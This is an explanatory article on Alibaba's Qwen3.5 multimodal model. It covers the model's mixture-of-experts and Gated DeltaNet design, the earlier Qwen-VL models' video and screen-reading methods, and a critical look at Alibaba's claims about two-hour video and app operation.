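# Qwen3.5: joint training on text, images and video, two-hour video input, and operating apps by sight

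## What Alibaba released in February 2026

Qwen3.5 is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. The first, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, came out on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Chinese New Year. It is a large language model, a neural network that writes by predicting one piece of text after another, and it can also take in pictures and video. Alibaba's Qwen team posted it for anyone to download from Hugging Face and ModelScope, two public libraries of AI models. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, confirmed from the licence file that the terms are Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets users modify the model and sell products that use it.

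People who download the model get its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network for which training finds good values. In a formula that estimates a flat's rent as *a* times the floor area plus *b*, the parameters are *a* and *b*. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, which is what the first number in its name refers to. At two bytes each, they take up 794 gigabytes, close to the download size of 807 gigabytes given in *Qwen3.5*, a post on Willison's software weblog (Willison, 2026). Parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose developer publishes them. Alibaba published the weights and the configuration files, but not the training data.

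A day after the release, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third among open-weight models on its index of general ability, behind the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 (*Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026). The model had several successors by December 2026. Qwen lists Qwen3.6 (April) and Qwen3.8 (August) in its code repository, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers a Qwen4 model from the start of December.

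### What Alibaba claimed

In its press release, Alibaba (2026) called Qwen3.5 "natively multimodal" and wrote that it had trained the model on "trillions of vision-language tokens". A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input. To make a model natively multimodal, the developer trains one network on text, images and video together from early in training, instead of adding vision to a finished language model. In *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's technical blog post about the release, the Qwen team called this approach "early text-vision fusion". Before this release, Alibaba had separate text and vision lines, Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, as Artificial Analysis pointed out.

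A token is the unit of material a language model processes. In text, it is a word or part of one, so "unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". For pictures, a separate component called the vision encoder turns pixels into something the language network can process. *Ovis-Embedding*, a September 2026 paper on search models built on two of the smaller Qwen3.5 networks, says the encoder converts an image, or a sample of frames from a video, into a compact series of visual tokens, which then go into the same stream as the text. Each visual token is a list of numbers that represents a small patch of the picture. If a user submits a photograph of a till receipt and asks what the coffee cost, the network receives a single sequence, with the visual tokens for the receipt followed by the text tokens for the question.

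The model produces only text, so it can describe a photograph but cannot generate images or speech. It does not accept audio either. The model card, the reference sheet that accompanies the download, lists a language model and a vision encoder but no audio component, so the model receives a film as silent frames unless the user supplies the dialogue as subtitles. The card also includes sample queries that illustrate ordinary use. One pairs a photograph with the question "Where is this?" Another pairs a video with a question about how many porcelain jars were found in the niches of a tomb's main chamber.

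Alibaba's press release claims that Qwen3.5 supports "long-form video understanding (up to two hours) for analysis and summarization". The length of video a model can handle is limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Qwen3.5's window is 262,144 tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 393 A4 pages of text, and it has to hold the question, the material and the answer. Two hours of film at 24 frames a second contain 172,800 frames, which would overflow the window at even two tokens a frame, so the model has to work from a small sample of them. Alibaba's claim doesn't cover how often the model's answers are right or whether it can find one brief moment in a two-hour video.

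The remaining claim is that Qwen3.5 can "act as a visual agent that interacts with smartphones and computers". Researchers usually call such a system a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface, which is the windows, icons and buttons through which people operate a device. Suppose someone asks for an alarm at seven. The model receives a screenshot of the phone's home screen and writes an instruction to tap the clock icon at certain coordinates. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the tap and sends back a new screenshot. The model then writes the next instruction, and this repeats until the alarm is set or the attempt fails. Because the harness turns text into taps, a model that produces only text can operate a phone this way. The method is attractive because the agent uses the same screen as a person, so the app's maker need not provide a special connection for software. However,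 a misread button or a tap a few millimetres off can make all the later steps fail.

The Qwen team credits most of the model's improvement after its initial training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the model might try to return a parcel in a simulated online shop. A program checks whether the return went through, and training reinforces the steps that led to success, so nobody has to write out the right steps beforehand. Alibaba Cloud describes a training system that can accommodate millions of agent environments. The team does not disclose how many of them were phone or computer screens, so readers can't infer much about the visual agent from that figure.

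Alibaba gave cost at least as much space as sight in its press release, arguing that for most teams "the limiting factor isn't capability, it's cost". To reduce cost, the model uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token. The "A17B" in its name stands for these 17 billion active parameters. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains 512 small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a selector picks ten of them, and one more expert processes every token. In the phrase "the heron landed", the token for "heron" might go through experts 12, 87 and eight others, and the token for "landed" through a largely different set.

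Qwen3.5 chooses experts separately for each token at each layer. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026) describes this more coarsely, as ten networks, each suited to different tasks, handling a prompt. Using a small share of the parameters at a time saves computation, but all 397 billion have to stay in memory because a long prompt may well draw on most of the experts. The sample commands on Qwen's card spread the model over eight graphics processors. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max, an older Alibaba model with more than a trillion parameters, when the context is 32,000 tokens long, and 19 times as fast when it is 256,000. Part of that gain comes from three out of every four layers using a method that needs less computation for long inputs, which matters a good deal for video.

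### Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.5-Plus

Alibaba also used the name Qwen3.5-Plus at the launch, but was inconsistent about what it referred to. Its press release introduced Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as "also named 'Qwen3.5-Plus'". In the technical blog, the Qwen team treated them as separate models. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has downloadable weights, while Qwen3.5-Plus runs on Alibaba's servers and is available to customers through a service called Model Studio. Qwen3.5-Plus has a context window of one million tokens by default and comes with built-in tools. Qwen's model card falls between these two descriptions, calling Plus "the hosted version corresponding to" the downloadable model.

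Outsiders have described the release in different ways. Willison wrote of two models, "one open weights, one proprietary", and found the naming a little confusing. He quoted Junyang Lin, a Qwen researcher, who said Plus is a hosted version of the 397-billion-parameter model with the longer context window, web search and a code interpreter. The interpreter lets the model write and run small programs while it works on an answer. The research group Epoch AI lists the hosted product separately, as *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, and classes it as closed-weights.

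Lin's account is probably right, and the two products probably use the same network. Neither advertised difference requires different weights. Users can also extend the downloadable model's window to 1,010,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the markers that record each token's position. The model card includes instructions for this and a warning that the setting may hurt performance on shorter texts. Search and the code interpreter are software that runs outside the network. Still, only Alibaba knows which weights its servers run, and a hosted product can change without its users noticing.

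The distinction matters when reading test results because tools can change scores substantially. On BabyVision, a test of visual puzzles, the Qwen team reports that Qwen3.5 scores 52.3 with the code interpreter on and 43.3 with it off. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without tools should expect a score closer to 43.3. A result for Qwen3.5-Plus is good evidence about the downloadable model only if the tester states which tools were on and how long the context window was.

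### The technical report that has not appeared

AI developers often follow a release with a technical report, a long paper on how they built and tested the model. Alibaba published one for Qwen3 in 2025, and in the February blog post the Qwen team promised more results in "our upcoming technical report". That report does not seem to have come out by early December 2026, and SemiAnalysis states that Alibaba has published no formal report on Qwen3.5. In its code repository, which it updated in August for Qwen3.8, Qwen still asks researchers to cite the blog post. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper from November, cites it. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, by Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), covers a different model in the family, so its details may not apply to the February model.

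Even without the missing report, anyone can open the downloaded files and check the licence, the number of layers and experts, the default window and the total size. The press release, the blog and the model card are the only sources for how much training data Alibaba used, in what mixture, when it introduced images and video, and what the reinforcement-learning environments contained. They give few numbers, and the press release puts the vision-language tokens only in the "trillions". Joint training is the hardest of Alibaba's three claims for an outsider to test, because the finished weights do not show the order in which the training data was used. The speed comparisons with Qwen3-Max and the launch scores also come from Alibaba, though other people can rerun many of the tests.

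The two-hour figure for video is even less well documented. It appears in the press release, but the blog post reports scores on video tests without giving a maximum length. The model card mentions only "hour-scale videos", for which Qwen recommends raising the default limit on the size of video input. With the default settings, the model therefore receives fewer frames from a long video than Qwen advises.

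Even the blog post and the card do not always match. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, Qwen3.5 scores 79.9 in both, but the older Qwen3-VL scores 54.7 in the blog post and 72.5 on the card. Qwen3.5 therefore leads by about 25 points in the blog post and about 7 on the card, and neither document includes an explanation for the difference.

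## 2023 to 2025: how earlier Qwen models learned to read long videos and screens

Much of how Qwen3.5 handles video and screens comes from four earlier Alibaba models: Qwen-VL (August 2023), Qwen2-VL (September 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (February 2025) and Qwen3-VL (technical report November 2025). Each consists of a vision encoder, a language model that Alibaba had already trained on text, and a small network that connects the two.

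### Images of any size

*Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) resized every picture to a square, 224 pixels wide in the first stage of training and 448 pixels wide later. The encoder cut the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 1,024 of them at the larger size, and the connecting network condensed these into 256 visual tokens. A passport photo and a page of newsprint therefore got the same number of tokens, which was plenty for a face but far too few for small type. Qwen-VL could compare several pictures but did not handle video.

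*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) varies the number of tokens with the size of the picture. Its connecting network merges each block of two by two patches into one token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A thumbnail of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 64 tokens, plus two marking its start and end. A scanned page of 1,120 by 1,680 pixels becomes 2,400. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the mid-sized model scored 866 with variable budgets, using 1,924 tokens on average, and 786 with a fixed budget of 3,136 tokens per picture. The fixed budget was 1.4 points better on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, so the main gain was in efficiency.

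Large pictures require a lot of computation because the encoder compares every patch with every other patch, and the work grows with the square of the number of patches. For Qwen2.5-VL, the Qwen team limited most of these comparisons to windows of eight by eight patches. Only four of the encoder's 32 layers still compare patches across the whole picture, according to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

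Qwen2-VL was also the first of the four to take video. It sampled two frames a second and merged them in pairs, so each visual token covered the same small square in two consecutive frames. During training, Wang and colleagues limited each video to 16,384 tokens by lowering the resolution of its frames. They advertised the model for videos of more than 20 minutes, but a 20-minute video yields 1,200 pairs, and the training cap would leave fewer than 14 tokens for each. In their tests they used at most 768 frames from any video, which is one every 4.7 seconds for an hour-long video.

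### M-RoPE: a position in time, height and width

A language model uses a process called attention to compare tokens and work out which are relevant to one another. Attention alone ignores order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. Most current models solve this with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. For each comparison, the network represents a token as a list of numbers, typically 128 of them. RoPE treats the list as 64 pairs, each acting as a hand on a dial, and turns each hand by an angle equal to the token's position times that dial's speed. When the network compares two tokens, these rotations affect the result only through the difference between the tokens' angles, so the result reflects how far apart the tokens are.

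The dials run at different speeds. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRoPE*, give the speed of dial *n* as

$$\theta_n = \beta^{-2n/128}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \ldots, 63,$$

where β is a large constant. Dial 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, for each step in position, and every later dial turns more slowly. Fast dials separate neighbouring tokens well, and slow ones separate tokens that are thousands of steps apart.

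A single position number suits text but not pictures. If software numbers the patches of an image row by row, two patches that touch vertically end up a whole row apart. For Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues introduced multimodal RoPE, or M-RoPE, which gives each token three numbers (*t*, *h*, *w*) for time, height and width. It then splits the token's list *x* into three parts and turns each part by its own number. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on a related scheme, has a compact formula for this:

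$$\text{MRoPE}(x) = \text{concat}\left(R_t\,x^{(t)},\; R_h\,x^{(h)},\; R_w\,x^{(w)}\right)$$

Here *R* stands for the rotation and "concat" for joining the three parts up again.

A text token has the same value for all three numbers, so M-RoPE is identical to ordinary RoPE on pure text. In a still image, the time number stays constant while the height and width numbers follow the token's position in the grid. In a video, the time number also increases by one with each frame pair. Whenever the input switches between text and pictures, numbering resumes at one more than the highest number so far.

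If a prompt opens with five text tokens, they take the positions (0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4). A clip that follows them starts from 5. Say the clip has three frame pairs, each a grid of four rows and six columns. The visual token in the second frame pair, third row and fifth column has time 5 + 1 = 6, height 5 + 2 = 7 and width 5 + 4 = 9, so its position is (6, 7, 9). The token directly below it is at (6, 8, 9), and the token in the same place one frame pair later is at (7, 7, 9). Each of these neighbours differs from it by 1 in a single number. The highest number in the clip is 10, in the last column, so the next text token is at (11, 11, 11). With ordinary row-by-row numbering, the first visual token would have been number 45, the one below it 51, the one in the next frame pair 69, and the next text token 77.

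The smaller position numbers are useful because a model tends to do badly at positions higher than those in its training. Wang and colleagues ran their largest model on medium-length videos at up to 80,000 tokens, five times the training cap, and report that it held up well. They also trained one small model with M-RoPE and another with ordinary RoPE. The M-RoPE model scored 0.8, 2.1 and 2.4 points higher on three video tests, while most of the image results barely changed.

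### What Qwen3-VL changed

M-RoPE had a flaw that showed up in long videos. It assigned its 64 dials in blocks, the first 16 to time and 24 each to height and width. Time therefore got the fastest dials, which soon come full circle. If β is one million, even the slowest time dial is back where it started after about 160 steps, or less than three minutes at one frame pair a second. Two scenes far apart in a film can then carry almost the same time marking.

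Wei and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They took an existing needle test, which hides one distinctive frame in a long video and asks a question that only this frame answers, and added distractors, images that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. A model with M-RoPE became clearly less accurate. Its attention showed that it located the needle mainly through the vertical position numbers and hardly at all through time. Their scheme, which encodes time with the slowest rotations, beat M-RoPE by 12.4 points both with and without distractors.

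The Qwen team chose a different remedy, Interleaved M-RoPE, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It assigns the rotation frequencies that encode position to time, height and width in turn, so each axis has high frequencies for telling neighbouring positions apart and low frequencies for long distances. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) makes the same case for interleaving on screenshots, where height and width are encoded less well if each has only one band of frequencies.

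Researchers haven't settled whether interleaving is the best arrangement. *HoPE* (2025) proves that every existing way of dividing up the dials becomes unreliable over long enough inputs, including the one that reserves the slowest dials for time. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the choice of dials from the choice of position numbers, and interleaving changes only the choice of dials. The Qwen team writes that interleaving "significantly improves long-range positional modeling for video", but its report has no experiment that isolates the effect.

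Qwen3-VL's second new component, DeepStack, is meant to preserve fine detail in images. The early layers of a vision encoder pick up edges and strokes, and the late ones pick up objects and scenes. Earlier Qwen models passed on only the last layer's output, which may have lost some of the fine strokes. *DeepStack* (2024) had introduced the idea of feeding different visual tokens into different layers of the language model, instead of feeding them all into the first. The Qwen team adapted it by taking features from three levels of the encoder. A separate connecting network converts each set of features, and the model adds the results to its internal values for the same visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This creates no new tokens, so it takes up no extra room in the context window.

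The team tested DeepStack by training an internal 15-billion-parameter model with and without it on 200 billion tokens. With DeepStack, the average over eleven image tests rose from 74.7 to 76.0. Scores rose by 2.3 points on InfoVQA and by 1.6 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. These gains fit the idea that DeepStack preserves small print. The overall gain was modest, and Qwen3.5 drops DeepStack.

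The remaining change was to how the model represents time. In Qwen2-VL, the time number counted frame pairs, whatever the interval between them. A two-second sneeze covered four steps if the software sampled two pairs a second, but two steps at half that rate, so the model could not determine how long the sneeze lasted. Qwen2.5-VL tied the time numbers to actual time in the video, so that two seconds always raised the number by the same amount. But in long videos the numbers became very large, with wide gaps between them, and the model followed events less well. Learning the scheme also required training on videos at many different frame rates, which made the training data expensive.

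For Qwen3-VL, the team wrote the time into the input as text, placing a short label such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. Some training labels used seconds and others used hours, minutes and seconds, so that the model would learn both formats. The labels take up some of the context window, but the model can now match a question about what happens at 41 minutes to a label in its input. Alibaba has kept this approach. According to *RIG-RoPE* (2026), the report on Qwen3.5-Omni also found that widely spaced clock-based numbers weaken long-range modelling, and that model uses written timestamps too.

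### The two-hour needle test

The Qwen team claimed that Qwen2.5-VL could already understand videos lasting hours. The evidence was thin, because the team's tests used at most 768 frames and 24,576 visual tokens per video. For a two-hour film, that is about one frame every nine seconds, with 64 tokens for each pair of frames. Qwen3-VL had a much larger context window of 262,144 tokens (256K), and the team used a needle test to check whether the model could find things in it.

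The team tested Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, the largest version without extended reasoning, by inserting a conspicuous frame at different points in long videos. The model had to find the frame and answer a question about it. The software sampled one frame a second and adjusted the resolution to stay within a fixed budget of visual tokens. Accuracy was 100 per cent for videos of up to 30 minutes, which filled the 256K-token context window, wherever the frame was, and 99.5 per cent for videos of about two hours.

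Qwen3-VL's 99.5 per cent score on the two-hour needle test came from videos that took up about one million tokens, a length the team reached by rescaling positions with YaRN. Some press accounts wrongly place that result inside the 256K window. The arithmetic also rules this out. At one frame a second, thirty minutes is 1,800 frames, or about 146 tokens each in a 256K window, and two hours is 7,200 frames, or about 139 tokens each in a window of a million. Fitting two hours into 256K at the same frame rate would leave only about 36 tokens per frame. Qwen3-VL was fine-tuned on two-hour videos at 256K, so it can accept them, but the needle test provides no score for that setting.

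The result is good evidence that the model can find one conspicuous frame anywhere in a very long input. That is an achievement, since a model could easily lose track of material in the middle, but it is a narrow skill. The answer is in a single frame out of 7,200, and that frame stands out because it doesn't belong to the film. Wei and colleagues added distractors to their own test because they consider plain retrieval a superficial form of long-context understanding. The Qwen team mentions no distractors in its description.

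Ordinary questions about a film often require connecting several moments. Suppose a character pockets a key in the tenth minute, lends it to someone in the fiftieth and finds the door open in the hundredth. To work out who opened the door, a model has to connect these three unremarkable moments and notice that nothing in between changed who had the key. A model could score 100 per cent on the needle test and still fail to do this. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can put events in order, count how often something happens or summarise a plot. At one frame a second, it can't show whether a model would catch an action that falls between two frames.

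### From boxes to taps

Operating a phone by sight depends on grounding, which means finding the screen position of whatever an instruction refers to. Qwen-VL could already do this for objects in photographs. Bai and colleagues trained it to write the corner coordinates of a box around the object as ordinary text, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction regardless of the picture's size. Because the coordinates were text, the language model needed no new output component.

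Wang and colleagues use the same coordinate scale in Qwen2-VL to operate devices. The prompt lists the permitted actions, such as tapping a point or returning to the home screen. In their example, a user asks for a nearby pizza restaurant while the phone shows e-mails. The model returns to the home screen, then taps the map icon at (348, 291). On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the harness would convert this to a tap 376 pixels from the left and 698 from the top.

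Qwen2.5-VL switched to giving positions in actual pixels. The team argued that relative coordinates hide the true size of objects, and that a model trained on real dimensions would learn scale. Qwen3-VL returned to the range from 0 to 1,000, which the team said works better across screen resolutions and shapes and is easier for other software to use. For example, if a harness shrinks a screenshot before sending it, a pixel position refers to the shrunken copy and has to be converted back, but "halfway across" stays correct. Relative coordinates are less precise on large displays. On a monitor 3,840 pixels wide, one unit covers almost four pixels, which rarely matters for clicking a button but might for dragging a thin border.

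Much of the progress in reading and operating screens came from training data. For Qwen2.5-VL, the team collected screenshots from phones, websites and desktop computers, generated descriptions and element positions for them, and converted the actions on all three into one shared format. It also gathered recordings of complete tasks and added a reason for each step. For each reason, it marked the correct action on the screenshot, showed human and AI annotators the screen before and after, and asked them to explain the intention behind the action. The reasons were meant to keep the model from merely memorising sequences of taps. For Qwen3-VL, the team expanded the data with a system that generates new task recordings, and people checked a selection of them.

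The early scores show that finishing a task is much harder than getting one step right. On AITZ, a set of recorded phone tasks, the largest version of Qwen2-VL chose exactly the right action 72.1 per cent of the time, against 35.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model with a 72.1 per cent success rate at every step and no way to recover from mistakes would complete a ten-step task about 4 per cent of the time. On AndroidWorld, which tests whole tasks on a working Android system, the same Qwen2-VL model completed 6 per cent, even with software marking the elements on the screen.

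Qwen2.5-VL raised the AndroidWorld score to 35 per cent without the marks. On ScreenSpot Pro, which tests only grounding, the score rose from 1.6 to 43.6. On OSWorld, which uses a live desktop computer, it rose only from 2.4 to 8.8, while Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9 at the time. Better grounding was evidently not enough for long desktop tasks, which also require planning and recovery from errors.

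### Adding vision in stages

All four models started from a trained language model, and the teams had to add sight without damaging its ability to write and reason. They did this by freezing parts of the network, leaving those parameters unchanged while the rest trained. For Qwen-VL, Bai and colleagues first froze the language model and trained the encoder and the connecting network on 1.4 billion pairs of images and captions. They then unfroze everything and trained on seven tasks at once, including plain text to maintain the model's language skills. Finally, they froze the encoder and used 350,000 examples to teach the model to hold conversations.

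Later models followed a similar order with far more data. Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-VL on about 4.1 trillion, with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. For Qwen3-VL, the team started from Qwen3 and from SigLIP-2, an existing vision encoder that it had trained further on images of varying sizes. It then trained the combined model in four stages:

| Stage | Parts in training | Tokens | Longest sequence |
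|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connecting network only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal training | All | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long context | All | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Very long context | All | 100 billion | 262,144 |

Training on short sequences first saves money, because long ones are expensive and a model can learn what a cat looks like from short ones. The second stage included only a little video. The third included much more, along with examples of operating devices, and the last concentrated on long videos and documents. The model then went through fine-tuning on example answers, training on the outputs of stronger models, and reinforcement learning.

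The stage of Qwen3-VL's training that trains only the connecting network accounts for about 3 per cent of the tokens in the table. For the rest, the whole network trained together on a mixture of text and visual material. Qwen3-VL's training still differs from the approach Alibaba claims for Qwen3.5, because Qwen3 had already finished its training on text before it received any images.

Qwen3-VL seems to have lost little of its language ability. In the team's report, the largest model without extended reasoning beats Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an updated text-only model of the same size, on 5 of 17 language tests, including the AIME mathematics competition (74.7 against 70.3). It trails on the other 12, usually by one to three points. Among the versions that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-VL leads on 3 of 22. The team's claim that the largest model beats its text-only counterpart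 on most language tests is therefore a bit too favourable.

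## February 2026: how Qwen3.5 was trained on text, images and video together

Alibaba says it mixed images and video into Qwen3.5's training material early on. It also replaced attention in three quarters of the language network's layers with Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that needs less computation. Because Alibaba made both changes in the same model, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

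### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user submits a 1,280 by 960 pixel photograph of a weather map and asks how warm it is in Oslo. As in the earlier models, a vision encoder processes the photograph in patches, and a small connecting network, here called the merger, turns neighbouring patches into visual tokens. Each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, the format the language network uses. If the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels and the merger joins them in two-by-two blocks, 4,800 patches become 1,200 visual tokens. Bazi, Al Rahhal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* that without DeepStack, the visual tokens enter the language network only at the first layer.

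The model splits the question into tokens from a vocabulary of about 248,000 entries and simply looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each. The same layers then process text and visual tokens together. M-RoPE still marks the positions, but in Qwen3.5 it rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers that an attention layer compares.

The sequence passes through 60 layers. Each layer has a mixing step, in which each token picks up information from the tokens before it, and an expert step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary, chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. By default, it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

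Qwen describes the layout as 15 identical blocks of four layers. In each block, the first three layers use Gated DeltaNet for the mixing step and the fourth uses full attention. The model therefore has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 full-attention layers, and all 60 have an expert step.

In the expert step, each token goes through ten of the layer's 512 experts and the shared expert. If each expert has the usual three matrices, each 4,096 by 1,024, the experts hold about 387 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters. The eleven experts that a token uses in each layer hold only 8.3 billion parameters across all 60 layers. Most of the other active parameters must be in the mixing steps.

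Qwen's model card lists a single pool of experts for visual and text tokens. Alibaba has not reported whether some of them specialise in images, but some experts did in the much smaller models that Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Sorbonne University trained for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. In models with eight experts per layer, specialisation was strongest in the first and last layers. Models that learned how to assign tokens to experts also performed better than those with a fixed rule that sent images to one expert and text to another.

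### How Gated DeltaNet works

In full attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is a search term. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and returns a mixture of their values, weighted towards the best matches. Because the layer keeps every key and value, it can use any earlier token, but the computation for a whole input grows with the square of the input's length.

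A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead and updates it after every token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give the update as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

and the layer reads from the memory by computing $o_t = S_t q_t$. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
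| $S_t$ | The memory after token *t*, a table of numbers |
| $k_t$, $v_t$, $q_t$ | The token's key, value and query; the key has length 1 |
| $\alpha_t$ | The share of the old memory that the layer keeps, between 0 and 1 |
| $\beta_t$ | How strongly the layer writes the new value, between 0 and 1 |
| $I$ | The identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged |
| $k_t^{\top}$ | The key written as a row instead of a column |
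| $o_t$ | The result of the search |

The model computes α and β afresh for each token. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to follow:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\right)k_t^{\top}$$

The layer weakens its old memory, looks up what the memory then holds under the new key, and moves that stored value partway toward the new value.

Suppose a video forecast shows temperatures for several cities. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is one number and each key is two numbers, so the memory is a row of two numbers. Oslo's key is (1, 0) and Rome's is (0, 1). The memory starts at (5, 25), so a query for Oslo returns 5 degrees and a query for Rome returns 25.

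The next token shows Oslo at 12 degrees, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.75. Fading reduces the memory to (4, 20). The value for Oslo is now 8 too low, so the layer adds three quarters of the difference, which is 6, and the memory becomes (10, 20). Oslo's value has moved most of the way to 12, while Rome's has dropped by 5 degrees only because of fading.

The video next shows Cairo at 32 degrees. Keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, and with two numbers per key, no direction is at right angles to both Oslo's key and Rome's. If Cairo's key is (0.6, 0.8), the memory currently returns 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 for Cairo, which is 10 too low. With β = 0.5 and α so close to 1 that fading is negligible, the layer adds half of that difference, 5, along Cairo's key. This adds (3, 4) to the memory, which becomes (13, 24) and now returns 27 for Cairo. But the update also changes Oslo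 from 10 to 13 and Rome from 20 to 24, although the video showed nothing new about either.

### Why every fourth layer keeps full attention

Yang and colleagues call this interference a memory collision, and it becomes unavoidable once a sequence has more tokens than a key has numbers. Keys in Qwen3.5 have 128 numbers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 64 memories of 128 by 128, or about a million numbers, whether the input is one photograph or a whole film. The weather map alone has 1,200 visual tokens, so the layer has to compress them.

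Compression works well when the model can separate what is worth keeping from the rest. Yang and colleagues trained several models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could retrieve an item hidden in a long text. A version without memory fading scored 98.8 per cent at 8,000 tokens when the surrounding text was repetitive filler. It scored only 18.6 per cent at 4,000 tokens when the item was a number hidden in real essays, because its memory filled up with irrelevant material. Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2 per cent on that second test. When a long random identifier replaced the number, though, its score fell from 84.2 per cent at 2,000 tokens to 27.6 per cent at 4,000. A serial number in a photograph is similar to such an identifier, because a nearly correct answer is useless.

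The order of the input adds to the problem. In the weather example, the photograph comes before the question, so a Gated DeltaNet layer has to compress the map without information about which city matters. A full-attention layer still has the keys and values of all 1,200 visual tokens when it processes the word "Oslo".

Yang and colleagues also tested hybrid models that combine Gated DeltaNet with attention. On six question sets that require finding facts in a passage, pure Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6, an ordinary attention model 37.0, and two hybrids 39.0 and 40.1. The hybrids' attention layers covered only about 2,000 tokens at a time, but the passages were no longer than that, so the limit made no difference. These results support combining the two mechanisms, at least in small models and on short text. They don't show that one attention layer in four is the best ratio, and Alibaba's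 announcement includes no comparison of ratios for Qwen3.5.

### The decoding-speed claims

For each new token a model generates, a full-attention layer has to fetch the keys and values of all earlier tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer fetches only its fixed-size memory. Han and colleagues say this speeds up generation in Qwen3.5-Omni, which uses the same hybrid design.

The 8.6-fold and 19-fold speed-ups that Alibaba advertises are relative to the much larger Qwen3-Max. Alibaba Cloud also compares Qwen3.5 with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is a more informative baseline because it is closer in size. Qwen3.5 is 3.5 times as fast as that model with 32,000 tokens of context and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. It has 17 billion active parameters against 22 billion, which would explain a factor of only about 1.3. The hybrid layers probably account for much of the rest, since the advantage doubles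 as the context grows. Qwen3.5 can also draft several tokens ahead and check them together, which may have helped.

These figures measure throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, so an individual user may notice a smaller gain. Alibaba does not say what hardware it used or how many requests the server handled at once. The figures also exclude the time the model takes to read the input, which will be most of the wait when someone submits a long video and wants a one-line answer.

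### What early fusion changes in training

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and training adjusts its parameters when the prediction is poor. For example, a web page about bicycle repair might have a photograph of a derailleur between two paragraphs. Text-only training would drop the photograph, but early fusion keeps its visual tokens in place, so the model can use them to predict the words that follow. If the model gets the name of the part wrong, the correction changes the language network while its basic abilities are still forming. Qwen3-VL's language network had already learned those abilities from text by the time it received such corrections.

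*Ovis-Embedding*, a paper from another Alibaba team, confirms that Qwen3.5 was trained on sequences that interleave text, images and video. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3.5 was trained on far more visual and text data than Qwen3, with expanded science and video material.

Training on mixed data can waste a lot of computing time. Developers split a large model across many processors, and the best split depends on the network's shape. The vision encoder is small, and its workload is uneven because one batch may contain a long video and the next only text. The language network is much larger, and its workload is steadier. If both parts use the same split, many processors sit idle waiting for others to finish.

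The Qwen team split the model's vision and language parts across processors in different ways and ran some of their computation at the same time. Alibaba Cloud writes that this overlap exploits the model's "sparse activations" but doesn't explain how. This may mean that processors do vision computation when they would otherwise be waiting for tokens to reach their experts. The team reports that training on text, images and video reached nearly 100 per cent of the throughput of text-only training.

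That figure would remove one practical objection to joint training, that images slow it down. But the figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of visual data, since a mixture with few images would train at close to text-only speed anyway. Images also still require computation, because the language network has to process every visual token.

The team also stored many intermediate numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, keeping 16 bits for sensitive layers. This halved the memory used for those numbers and made training more than 10 per cent faster. Alibaba Cloud says the method remained stable over tens of trillions of tokens.

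### Is Qwen3.5 "native"?

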